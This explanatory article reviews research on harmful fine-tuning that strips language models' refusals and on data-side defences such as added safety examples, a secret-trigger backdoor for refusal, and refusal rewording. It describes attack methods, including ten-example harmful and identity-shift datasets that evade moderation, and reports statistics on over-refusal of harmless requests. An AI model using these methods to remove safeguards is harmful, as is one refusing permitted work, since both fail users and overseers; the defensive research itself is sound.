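# Defending language models against harmful fine-tuning by changing the training data

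## How fine-tuning data weakens a model's refusals

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that weakens a language model's safety training, on purpose or by accident. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware, but a chatbot may stop refusing them after further training on new examples. An attacker can choose examples that remove the refusals, and a company that only wants better summaries of its customer calls can remove some of them without noticing. Some defences change only the training data. The defender adds examples of refusals, ranks the examples and drops the worst, filters them by their effects inside the model, or rewrites them.

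### What a training example does

A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, which number in the billions even in fairly small models. Fine-tuning takes a model that already works and trains it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the answer that the model ought to give, and training shifts the weights so that this answer becomes more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as:

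minimise over Δθ: Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the weights of the safety-trained model and Δθ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them. In example i, sᵢ is the system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation), uᵢ is the user's message and aᵢ is the desired answer. The term −log p is the loss, which is summed over the tokens of the answer and is small when the model already gives the answer a high probability. Each example's gradient gives the change in the weights that training on it would cause. The training program averages the gradients of a small batch of examples, updates the weights, and goes on to the next batch; one pass through the dataset is an epoch. The formula has no term for preserving refusals, so they last only if training on the examples happens not to weaken them.

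Many experiments in this field use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights. For each chosen weight matrix, LoRA trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. The thin matrices hold a small fraction of the full model's parameters, so fine-tuning needs far less memory.

Safety training uses much the same methods as other fine-tuning. A developer usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, then applies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the answers people prefer more likely. This gives the model a high probability of refusing harmful requests, but that probability can collapse quickly. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the first word of the answers to harmful requests while they fine-tuned three small open models on data that included harmful examples. At the start, two of the models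 always opened with "I", as in "I cannot", and the third did so about 85% of the time. Within 10 to 25 training steps, "Sure" had replaced "I" in all three.

### The fine-tuning service

Anyone who downloads a model with open weights can fine-tune it at home. For closed models the usual route has been a fine-tuning service, in which a customer uploads data and the provider trains and hosts the model. In OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company's guide for developers, the process goes roughly like this:

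1. The customer prepares a file of at least ten examples, each with a prompt and the right answer.
2. The customer uploads the file, picks a base model and a training method, and starts the job.
3. OpenAI trains the model on the file.
4. OpenAI tests the result in 13 safety categories, including harassment, self-harm and advice on illicit acts, and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail.
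5. The customer gets an identifier for the new model and sends requests to it over the internet.

The customer controls the whole training file but little else. When Qi and colleagues used the service in 2023, the only training setting they could change was the number of epochs, and the company kept the weights. The provider controls the earlier safety training, the training algorithm, and whether to release the fine-tuned model, and it can also change the file. A defence that works on the data is applied after the customer uploads the file and before training begins. Microsoft, for example, screens customers' files at import.

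The provider does not know which examples in a customer's upload are harmful. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual threat model. The upload is mostly ordinary task data with a small share of harmful examples, which the customer may have added deliberately or may not know about. The provider has some labelled data of its own, such as harmful requests paired with either refusals or compliant answers, but the harmful examples in the upload differ from those in its own data. The provider must keep the model safe and still deliver the improvement the customer is paying for.

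OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to *Deprecations*, its list of products being retired, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining active customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. The threat is not limited to OpenAI, however. Nguyen and colleagues name Mistral as another provider, and people who fine-tune open models on data they have not read can weaken the models' refusals by accident.

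### Three kinds of dangerous data

Qi and colleagues made the problem widely known with experiments on Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown in October 2026. The experiments are now dated, but their division of fine-tuning data into three kinds is still in use.

The most obvious kind of data that weakens refusals pairs a harmful request with an answer that complies. Identity-shift data contains nothing harmful, but it trains the model to take on a new role in which obedience comes first, and the model loses its refusals along with its old role. Ordinary instruction data, such as the public Alpaca and Dolly collections of everyday tasks with answers, can also weaken refusals, though the people who supply it mean no harm.

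To measure the damage, Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. The starting rates differ between rows because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
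|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful pairs, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful pairs, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shift examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and on Llama-2 it took five training steps. The test instructions did not overlap with the training pairs, so the models had not simply memorised ten bad answers. In a policy brief on the work, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concludes that the training removes a guardrail from behaviour the models already had. The small amount of data needed is consistent with that conclusion.

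Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the ten examples in the identity-shift row. Attackers can write data that passes a filter and still does harm, so screening uploads may not be enough to solve the problem.

Ordinary data weakened refusals less, but it did weaken them in every case that Qi and colleagues tried. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Refusals weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training for helpfulness may conflict directly with refusing, but they did not decide between these explanations.

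Later evidence suggests that fine-tuning mainly pulls a model towards compliance, rather than making it worse at recognising harmful requests. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes inside a layer while reading a text. They identified two directions in the space of activations, one between harmful and harmless prompts and the other from refusals to compliant answers. After fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on ordinary data, they fed it harmful requests and found that the activations had moved a long way towards compliance and hardly at all along the harmfulness direction. Harmful and harmless prompts still formed separate clusters. The model therefore seems to retain the information that a request is harmful but answers anyway. This was measured on one small model, and the pull towards compliance may not be the only explanation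 for every dataset, but the result suggests that later defences can look for examples that push a model towards compliance. Other work has found that a small part of the ordinary data causes most of the damage.

### How fragile open models are now

Newer models are still vulnerable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering, most of them fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 training runs and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. They graded answers with StrongREJECT, which gives a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that comply more fully, specifically and convincingly.

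Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five that other researchers had hardened. In a smaller trial, the larger model was no more resistant. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

These results are worst cases because the attacker in *TamperBench* holds the weights and, in the malicious fine-tuning runs, trains only on harmful data. A data filter cannot stop someone who can choose not to run it. The benign runs are more relevant to a fine-tuning service or a careful company. Harm rose in those runs too, with little loss of ability. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harm score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after the malicious kinds. If a model's safety training does not hold by itself, whoever controls the fine-tuning data has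 a reason to inspect it.

### The mixture, and how researchers measure harm

Most papers on data defences assume that a dataset is a blend of two sources. Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, write it as

P = λ·P_harmful + (1 − λ)·P_benign

where P is the distribution from which the examples come and λ, the contamination ratio, is the share of harmful ones. With λ = 0.1, a file of 3,000 examples holds about 300 harmful ones, without labels. The formula is tidy for openly harmful pairs. It is less so for ordinary data, where P_benign itself does damage. Zhang and colleagues keep the mixture but count an example as harmful if it degrades safety, whatever its wording. Which of these two meanings a filter uses largely decides what it can catch.

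The most common measure after training is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Hu and colleagues compute it by searching each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and counting any answer without one as a successful attack. This method is quick but crude, because it also counts muddled or harmless replies as successes.

A harmfulness score grades the content of the answers, and papers use the name for two scales. Choi and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues report the percentage of answers that a moderation model labels harmful. Qi and colleagues and Hu and colleagues report an average grade from 1 to 5, given by a language model acting as judge. The average grade and the ASR can lead to different conclusions about the same run. In one of Hu and colleagues' runs, the ASR was 16% but the average grade was 1.31. Since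 no answer can score below 1, at most about 8% of the answers could have received a 5, so at least half of the answers counted as successes fell short of full compliance.

A low ASR means little if the defence has also increased over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A high harmfulness score can also mislead if the model has lost much of its ability. Without a limit on this loss, the search in *TamperBench* produced a version of Qwen3-8B that scored as very harmful but whose MMLU-Pro result had fallen from 59% to 18%.

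Researchers usually measure the filter itself, before any training, by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUROC does not depend on λ, but λ matters in practice. If 10 examples in 1,000 are harmful, a filter that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest deletes nine harmful examples and about 50 good ones.

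None of these measures was designed for emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code. Such a model may refuse a request for malware but still give malicious advice in reply to an innocent question, and a test of only harmful requests would miss that advice.

### Why task accuracy does not reveal the damage

Customers normally judge a fine-tuned model by how well it does the job, but models with nearly identical task scores can differ greatly in safety. Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 dialogue summaries plus 100 openly harmful pairs. The summary score, which measures overlap with reference summaries, rose from 0.34 to 0.53, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 4% to 98%. When the 100 bad examples came from a milder collection of toxic conversations, the summary score was again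 0.53, but the ASR was 16%. With identity-shift examples, the figures were 0.51 and 75%, though those runs used more epochs and a higher learning rate, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

Choi and colleagues found the same thing on question-answering data for Llama-2. At λ = 0.3 the moderation model labelled 40.9% of answers harmful, against 32.0% when they removed every example labelled harmful before training. Helpfulness, measured as similarity to good reference answers, was 0.504 in one case and 0.509 in the other. (The 32.0% is a reminder that clean labels do not bring the harm down to zero.)

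A model can learn both the task examples and the harmful ones because they call for different responses, and a test of the task won't reveal the harmful behavior because it contains no harmful requests. OpenAI advises customers to set aside part of their dataset for testing, which is sensible for measuring task performance but only gives them more questions of the same kind as the task.

Accuracy sometimes falls slightly as the share of harmful examples rises. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, mainly school mathematics problems. When they raised the harmful share from zero to 25%, harmful answers rose from 2% to 28% and accuracy fell from 12.2% to 10.5%. The drop in accuracy may be partly because the harmful examples replaced 250 mathematics problems. When they kept the harmful share at 20% and enlarged the dataset, accuracy improved but safety got worse.

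## Adding safety examples to the training data

The simplest defence is to add a term for refusals to the fine-tuning loss, which otherwise has none, by training on safety examples. Each example pairs a harmful request with a safe answer, usually a refusal. The provider keeps a stock of these examples, adds some of them to the customer's file, and trains on the combined data. This takes little extra work, since nobody has to read the customer's data and the finished model needs no more compute to run. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that closed services could make such additions mandatory.

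### What the extra examples do to the loss

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, write the combined goal as a weighted sum:

L_total(θ) = L_user(θ) + ρ · L_align(θ)

Here L_user is the average loss on the customer's examples, L_align is the average loss on the safety examples, and ρ is the weight on L_align. If a provider mixes N customer examples with m safety examples and the training program draws from the mixture at random, every example counts equally, so the set sizes fix ρ at m/N. For example, adding 90 safety examples to a file of 3,000 customer examples gives ρ = 0.03.

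Even such a small weight can matter, because an example has a large effect on the model only when the model gets it wrong. Suppose the answer to a harmful request can open in just two ways, with a refusal (probability q) or with compliance (probability 1 − q). The loss on a safety example is −log q, and its gradient with respect to the model's internal score for refusing has size 1 − q. When the model refuses 99% of the time, the gradient has size 0.01. If the customer's data lower q to 0.5, the gradient grows to 0.5, fifty times as large. Safety examples therefore have almost no effect while the model refuses reliably, but a much larger one once it refuses less often. Ordinary task data contain no harmful requests, so they do little to counteract the safety examples.

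Harmful examples do resist, because they train the opposite answer to the same kind of request. With h harmful examples, s safety examples and a model that cannot tell their requests apart, the total loss on the two groups is

−h · log(1 − q) − s · log q

which is smallest at q = s/(h + s). Ten safety examples against 100 harmful ones would leave the model refusing 9% of the time, and 100 against 100 would leave it refusing half the time. Real runs start from a model that refuses almost everything and usually stop short of this minimum, so they can end up safer than that. In this simplified picture, what counts is the number of safety examples per harmful example, and their share of the whole file matters much less. A dose that works on a nearly clean upload can fail on a dirtier one of the same size.

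Yi and colleagues measured the conflict by computing one gradient on the customer's data and another on the safety examples, then taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when a step that helps one objective hurts the other. It was 0.02 for clean customer data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was, falling with every increase in the harmful share. These values are small, but with millions of trainable weights, two unrelated gradients would have a cosine very close to zero.

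### Safety-Tuned LLaMAs

The method goes back to *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), which addressed a different problem. In 2023 many people were using general datasets such as Alpaca to teach raw language models such as Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. These raw models had no safety training, so there were no refusals to protect. Bianchi and colleagues read 50 answers that a LLaMA model trained this way had given to malicious instructions, and they judged 44 unsafe.

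Researchers built safety examples from 2,000 questions drawn at random from a collection in which hired testers had tried to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn each question into an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request to write a step-by-step guide. The same model then wrote a safe answer, usually a refusal, and the researchers reviewed the answers by hand. They mixed 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 Alpaca instructions, so safety data made up between 0.5% and 9% of each mixture. They trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture with LoRA for four epochs.

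The harmful test prompts included:

- 100 malicious instructions;
- 178 instructions that asked for hateful text;
- 40 instructions on controversial subjects such as vaccination and immigration;
- 100 instructions about physical safety, whose unsafe versions asked the model to justify dangerous advice;
- 100 harmful questions.

The test for over-refusal used 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, a suite of safe requests that contain alarming words, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" A small model trained on human ratings scored the harm in each answer from 0 to 4, and OpenAI's moderation tool provided a second measure. Two of the researchers also compared some answers without knowing which model had written them.

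Harm began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. The often-repeated figure that about 3% safety data is enough comes from this result. The larger LLaMA and Falcon behaved much the same way. Ordinary ability barely changed. As the number of safety examples rose from zero to 2,000, LLaMA 7B went from 77.2% to 77.1% on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, and from 79.7% to 79.3% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

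With 2,000 safety examples, the model over-refused on more than half of XSTest's harmless prompts, a drawback that Bianchi and colleagues call exaggerated safety. They suspected that the training data had too few harmless requests that looked harmful, so training did little to teach the model the difference.

The form of the examples also mattered. Models trained on the testers' original questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than models trained on the same material rewritten as instructions. Bianchi and colleagues did not test jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), and their harm scorer marked some harmless answers to everyday Alpaca instructions as harmful. The direction of the main result is still convincing because the hand comparison agreed with it.

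### From instruction tuning to a defence

Teaching refusals to a model that has none is easier than preserving them when a customer's fine-tuning data tend to weaken them. Qi and colleagues tried to preserve refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo by mixing safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues into three kinds of fine-tuning data. The table shows the harmfulness rate (the share of answers graded 5 out of 5), with the number of added safety examples in brackets.

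| Fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | No safety examples | Smallest dose | Middle dose | Largest dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful pairs | 1.8% | 91.8% | 72.1% (10) | 26.4% (50) | 23.0% (100) |
| 10 identity-shift examples | 0% | 87.3% | 43.3% (3) | 40.0% (5) | 13.0% (10) |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 21.8% (250) | 19.7% (500) | 22.1% (1,000) |

Adding safety examples helped at every amount tested but never restored the model's original safety. When there were as many safety examples as openly harmful pairs, 23% of answers were still fully harmful. That is better than the simple formula's 50%, though a grade of 5 is also a stricter test than compliance. The Alpaca row is harder to explain by competition between safety examples and harmful ones, because Alpaca contains no openly harmful pairs, yet increasing the safety examples from 250 to 1,000 brought no further improvement.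 Qi and colleagues point out that the model's original safety came from reinforcement learning with human feedback, and that supervised training on a few refusals may not reproduce it.

Another weakness is that safety examples protect best against requests that resemble them. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* had already hinted at this, and *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) gives clearer evidence. It trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with and without 2,483 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues. On short, direct harmful requests, the safety examples cut the ASR from 11% to 0.25% in one prompt format and from 46% to 1.25% in another. On harmful requests that began like a mathematics problem, and so resembled the customer's own task, they cut it only from 22% to 14% and from 41% to 13%. Before fine-tuning, the ASR on those requests was 4% in both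 formats. These are single runs, but the difference between the two kinds of request is large.

Later papers adopted the method, under the name SafeInstr, as a standard defence to compare against, but they used very different proportions of safety examples. *Safe LoRA* (2024), which proposes a rival defence, added ten safety examples to 100 harmful ones. Yi and colleagues used 100 safety examples, and the share of harmful answers rose from 3.1% to 37.5% as they increased the number of harmful examples from 50 to 250. *GR-SAP* (2026), whose safety examples are synthetic, makes them 10% of the training set by default and finds this enough to retain safety on its tasks. A poor score for SafeInstr may therefore reflect too few safety examples as much as a weak method, and a good score is little evidence that the method would work on data with a larger share of harmful examples.

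The choice of safety examples also matters. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, added random samples from three public safety datasets to seven ordinary tasks and trained three models on the mixtures. Some of the resulting models were much safer, others barely changed, and a few were less safe, which is one reason later methods select the examples or tie them to a secret prompt. Clean examples can even help an attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean, contrasting examples to poisoned ones that have little effect on their own can create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only with a particular cue.

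### How much over-refusal the safety data cause

A few hundred refusals may help, but adding many more may make a model refuse harmless requests too. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) raised the number of refusal examples for a small Brazilian Portuguese model to 1,539 but kept only 200 general examples in the mixture. The model refused half of their 34 harmless test requests.

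They then ran a more controlled trial, holding fixed the refusals and 280 examples of helpful answers to harmless requests and varying only the amount of general instruction data. As general data rose from 10% to 50% of the mixture, over-refusal fell from 11 of the 34 requests (32.4%) to two (5.9%). At 60%, it rose to four. The model refused all 16 harmful test requests when general data made up 30% or less of the mixture, and 14 or 15 above that. With so few prompts and one run per mixture, these results don't reliably show the exact best proportion, but the drop from 11 to two is large enough to take seriously.

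But the proportion of refusals cannot be the whole explanation. Refusals still made up about 42% of the Portuguese mixture at the 50% point, while safety examples made up only 9% of the mixture that made LLaMA refuse more than half of the XSTest prompts. The comparison is loose because the models and test prompts differ, but the 280 helpful answers may explain part of the difference. Some of them answered sensitive requests, such as how to help a friend in crisis, that an earlier version of the model had wrongly refused.

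Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested this idea with harmless prompts that look like attacks. They started from 5,000 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in role-play or a hypothetical story. The model to be trained answered each prompt 64 times, and three judge models voted on whether each answer was harmful. Prompts that drew harmful answers sometimes but not always went into the training pool, each paired with one of the model's own safe answers. This left 2,388 prompts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 2,488 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The first run trained each model on the half of its pool that had drawn harmful answers most often. The second run alternated those prompts with an equal number of harmless lookalikes, which used the same framing for an innocent request. The lookalikes were paired with helpful answers. The third run used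 a random half of the pool with the same lookalikes.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the 8-billion-weight model and the second for the 3-billion-weight one.

| Training data | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% / 20.1% | 22.4% / 14.3% | 4.5% / 5.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% / 1.1% | 83.8% / 90.0% | 32.0% / 55.1% |
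| Hardest half plus lookalikes | 5.1% / 3.4% | 49.0% / 66.2% | 14.3% / 19.0% |
| Random half plus lookalikes | 7.9% / 6.8% | 30.0% / 52.4% | 16.7% / 13.7% |

Training on jailbreaks alone nearly eliminated successful attacks, mainly by making the models refuse anything that resembled a jailbreak, including harmless lookalikes. The models also refused more plain requests, and the smaller model refused over half of them. When Gupta and colleagues trained on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts instead, refusals of lookalikes rose by at most 10 percentage points, so fine-tuning itself was not the main cause of the excess refusals. Adding lookalikes to the training data recovered a good part of the lost helpfulness but raised the attack success rate (ASR) by a few percentage points. Even with the best mixture, the larger model still refused 30% of one set of lookalikes and 40% of another.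 Training on the hardest prompts protected the models better than training on a random half, but it also led to more refusals of lookalikes.

These runs contained no customer task and no harmful examples. They show the downsides of safety data when it makes up most of what a model trains on, a far larger share than a service would normally add. It is still unknown whether lookalikes help as much when they make up 3% or 10% of a contaminated upload.

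### Training on reasons instead of refusal phrases

Rewording the safe answers is another way to reduce over-refusal. Most refusals in Bianchi and colleagues' dataset have two parts, a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot" and a reason why the request is dangerous or illegal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the two parts. They took 256 of the safety examples, had a larger model rewrite the answers in several forms, and mixed each version with 1,024 Alpaca examples. They then fine-tuned four open models that, like the original LLaMA, had no instruction or safety training.

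The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, and each column covers two test sets. The harmless requests resemble harmful ones, and a judge model counted partial or overcautious answers to them as refusals.

| Form of the safe answers | Harmful requests answered | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase, then reasons | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% |
| Refusal phrase only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% |
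| Reasons only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% |
| 15 different refusal phrases, then reasons | 2%, 2% | 55%, 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 2%, 4% | 44%, 46% |

Dropping the stock phrase made the model answer far more harmless questions, such as how to blow up a balloon, while harmful answers rose slightly or not at all. Mistral-7B showed a similar pattern. Its rate of answering harmless questions that resemble harmful ones rose from 49% to 75% and from 55% to 77%, while its rate of answering harmful requests rose from 1% to 4% and from 0% to 6%. On four sets of harder prompts, including jailbreaks, models trained on reasons alone complied about as often as those trained on both the phrase and reasons (20% against 21% for Llama). The trend was the same with larger safety sets.

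The last row of the table shows that "Thank you for asking!" did almost as much damage as an apology, even though it isn't a refusal. Kim and Kim conclude that repetition is part of the problem. When every safety example opens with the same words, the model can learn to predict that opening from an alarming word in the request while making little use of the rest of the sentence. Varying the phrase helped, but less than removing it.

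Kim and Kim checked this by adding the refusal phrase only to the roughly 51 training answers whose requests contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless requests containing "shoot" that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. With other chosen words, that share stayed at 88% or above. The result for "money" was less clean, because the model answered far fewer harmless requests containing "money" whichever word they chose.

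A provider could adopt this change with little effort, since it only requires rewriting existing safety examples. However, the evidence comes from models without earlier safety training and from mixtures without harmful examples. A safety-trained model already opens its refusals with a stock phrase, and nobody in these experiments tested whether reasons alone would keep an attacker's data from removing that habit. The change would also inflate any ASR computed by searching for refusal phrases, because a model trained on reasons may explain that a crime is illegal and dangerous without writing "I cannot".

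## Choosing safety examples and tying them to a secret prompt

Training on many refusals can make a model over-refuse, so providers want to protect it with as few safety examples as possible. One method adds a secret string to the safety examples, so that the model learns to refuse harmful requests when the string is present. Other methods leave the examples unmarked but choose them more carefully.

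### BackdoorAlign

A backdoor is normally an attack, in which someone plants a few poisoned examples that share a cue. Because the cue is so distinctive, poisoning about 1% of the data can be enough. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, turned this around and made refusal the behaviour that the cue sets off. Their method, known as BackdoorAlign, has four steps:

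1. The provider generates a secret string of 150 random tokens.
2. It puts the string in front of the system prompt in every safety example and leaves the customer's examples unchanged.
3. It fine-tunes the model on the mixture.
4. Once the model is in service, it puts the string in front of the system prompt of every request, harmful or not.

Write t for the secret string and t‖s for the string followed by the system prompt s. Training then minimises

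Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ) + Σⱼ −log p(aⱼ | t‖sⱼ, uⱼ; θ)

where i runs over the customer's examples and j over the safety examples. Apart from t, this is the ordinary loss on a mixture, which forces the model to compromise between safety examples and harmful ones. With t, the model can fit both sets by refusing when the string is there and complying when it isn't. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful examples may even strengthen the backdoor, because they show the model what to do when the string is missing.

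For the main test, they used 100 openly harmful pairs from Qi and colleagues. They added 11 safety examples, one for each category of harm in Qi and colleagues' benchmark, and tested the models on 275 other questions from that benchmark. The table gives the ASR, with the average harmfulness grade (1 to 5) in brackets.

| Training | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.3% (1.11) | 5.5% (1.25) |
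| 100 harmful pairs | 94.9% (4.68) | 75.6% (4.86) |
| The same plus 11 plain safety examples | 34.9% (2.49) | 60.0% (4.55) |
| The same plus 11 safety examples with the string | 3.6% (1.22) | 14.9% (1.73) |

On Llama-2 the string brought the ASR almost back to its original level. The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo looks weaker, but the ASR understates how much the string helped. The list of phrases that count as refusals includes words such as "illegal", which can also appear in a harmful answer. By this list, 40% of the answers from the model with plain safety examples were refusals. If all of them had been real refusals, graded 1, the average grade could not have exceeded 3.4. It was 4.55, so many of those "refusals" were harmful. Judged by the grades, the string helped GPT-3.5 Turbo far more than plain safety examples, which had almost no effect.

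Further trials on Llama-2 tested where the protection comes from. When Wang and colleagues left the string out of requests to the defended model, the ASR rose from 3.6% to 26.2%. When they added it to requests to the model trained on plain safety examples, the ASR barely changed (33.1%, against 34.9% without it). So the string works only if the model has learned to connect it with refusals. Random tokens also gave a lower ASR than a sensible system prompt of about the same length (3.6% against 7.3%), perhaps because the model can pick out an odd string more easily. Longer strings worked better, up to about 150 tokens.

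The choice of safety examples made a bigger difference. Drawing eleven questions at random from the benchmark, instead of one per category, gave an attack success rate of 7.6%, and using questions written by a language model gave 20.7%. The best result is probably due partly to safety examples that closely match the test questions.

BackdoorAlign also worked on more realistic uploads. When Wang and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful pairs with 1,000 dialogue summaries, the ASR was 72.0% with no defence, 22.6% with plain safety examples and 10.6% with BackdoorAlign. With 1,000 examples of writing database queries, the figures were 55.6%, 14.6% and 6.9%. The defence slightly lowered task performance, measured by overlap with reference answers, from 0.48 to 0.46 for summaries and from 0.95 to 0.91 for queries. On 100 identity-shift examples, BackdoorAlign cut Llama-2's ASR from 89.5% to 0.4%.

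Because every training example with the string is a refusal, the model might learn to refuse any request that follows it. The defended model's scores on general exams and everyday tasks stayed close to those of the undefended fine-tuned model, which suggests this didn't happen on a large scale. But those tests contain few harmless requests that look harmful, and Wang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal directly.

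The method assumes that the customer does not know the string. A customer who knew it could use the training data to break its link with refusals, so Wang and colleagues avoid meaningful sentences that a customer might guess. The method also assumes that the provider runs the finished model. A customer who had the weights could leave the string out and get a result close to the 26.2% above. BackdoorAlign therefore suits closed fine-tuning services but is of little use to people who release or download open models. The provider also has to process 150 extra tokens with every request.

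### Refusals from every category of harm

Wang and colleagues got their best result with refusals spread evenly over categories of harm. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested nearly the same method without a secret string. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and took their safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection.

Those examples include refusals of harmful requests, safe but helpful answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and answers to harmless requests. Pham and colleagues sorted them with a classifier and added 50 examples of a single type at a time. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. Their behaviour-aware sampling therefore keeps only those refusals, uses a language model to label each one with a category of harm, and draws equally from every category.

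The table shows the ASR on prompts from SALAD-Bench that include attack techniques. Without any safety examples it was about 58%.

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Spread over categories | Refusals only, spread over categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

With 150 examples, or 0.75% of the Alpaca data, the average harm score (0 to 4) fell from 2.37 to 1.48 with random choice and to 1.19 with behaviour-aware sampling. (The paper's abstract claims a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% extra data. The 41% matches a run with 100 examples, which is 0.5%.)

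Choosing safety examples carefully helps, but the number of examples matters more. At 150 examples, behaviour-aware sampling lowered the ASR by seven percentage points compared with random sampling, whereas adding another 100 random examples lowered it by 13 points. At 500 examples, the difference between the methods was about as large as the variation between runs. Careful selection is therefore most useful to a provider that has few good refusals or is worried about over-refusal, which rose with the number of safety examples.

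Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other models, using 50 and 100 safety examples. Behaviour-aware sampling gave a lower harm score every time, though sometimes only slightly. With 100 examples, it lowered Llama-3-Instruct's score from 0.83 to 0.70, but Mistral's only from 0.72 to 0.70.

They also tried taking examples from BeaverTails, a large public collection of questions and answers with safety labels. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite about 3,000 of its unsafe answers as refusals, which cost about $0.70. At every size they tested, these refusals protected the model better than a random sample of the answers that BeaverTails labels safe.

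### Examples that the model still gets wrong

An example labeled safe, then, does not necessarily teach refusal. This may be why randomly chosen safety examples made some models less safe when Zhang and colleagues tried them for *DataRx*. One supposedly safe answer in their data starts to explain how to slip an insect into someone's food.

Even a proper refusal may teach a model little if it would have refused anyway. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave three models a set of harmful requests and separated those each model refused from those it answered unsafely. They paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal, so that only the requests differed. For all three models, fine-tuning on the requests the model had answered unsafely gave a lower attack success rate (ASR) than fine-tuning on those it had refused.

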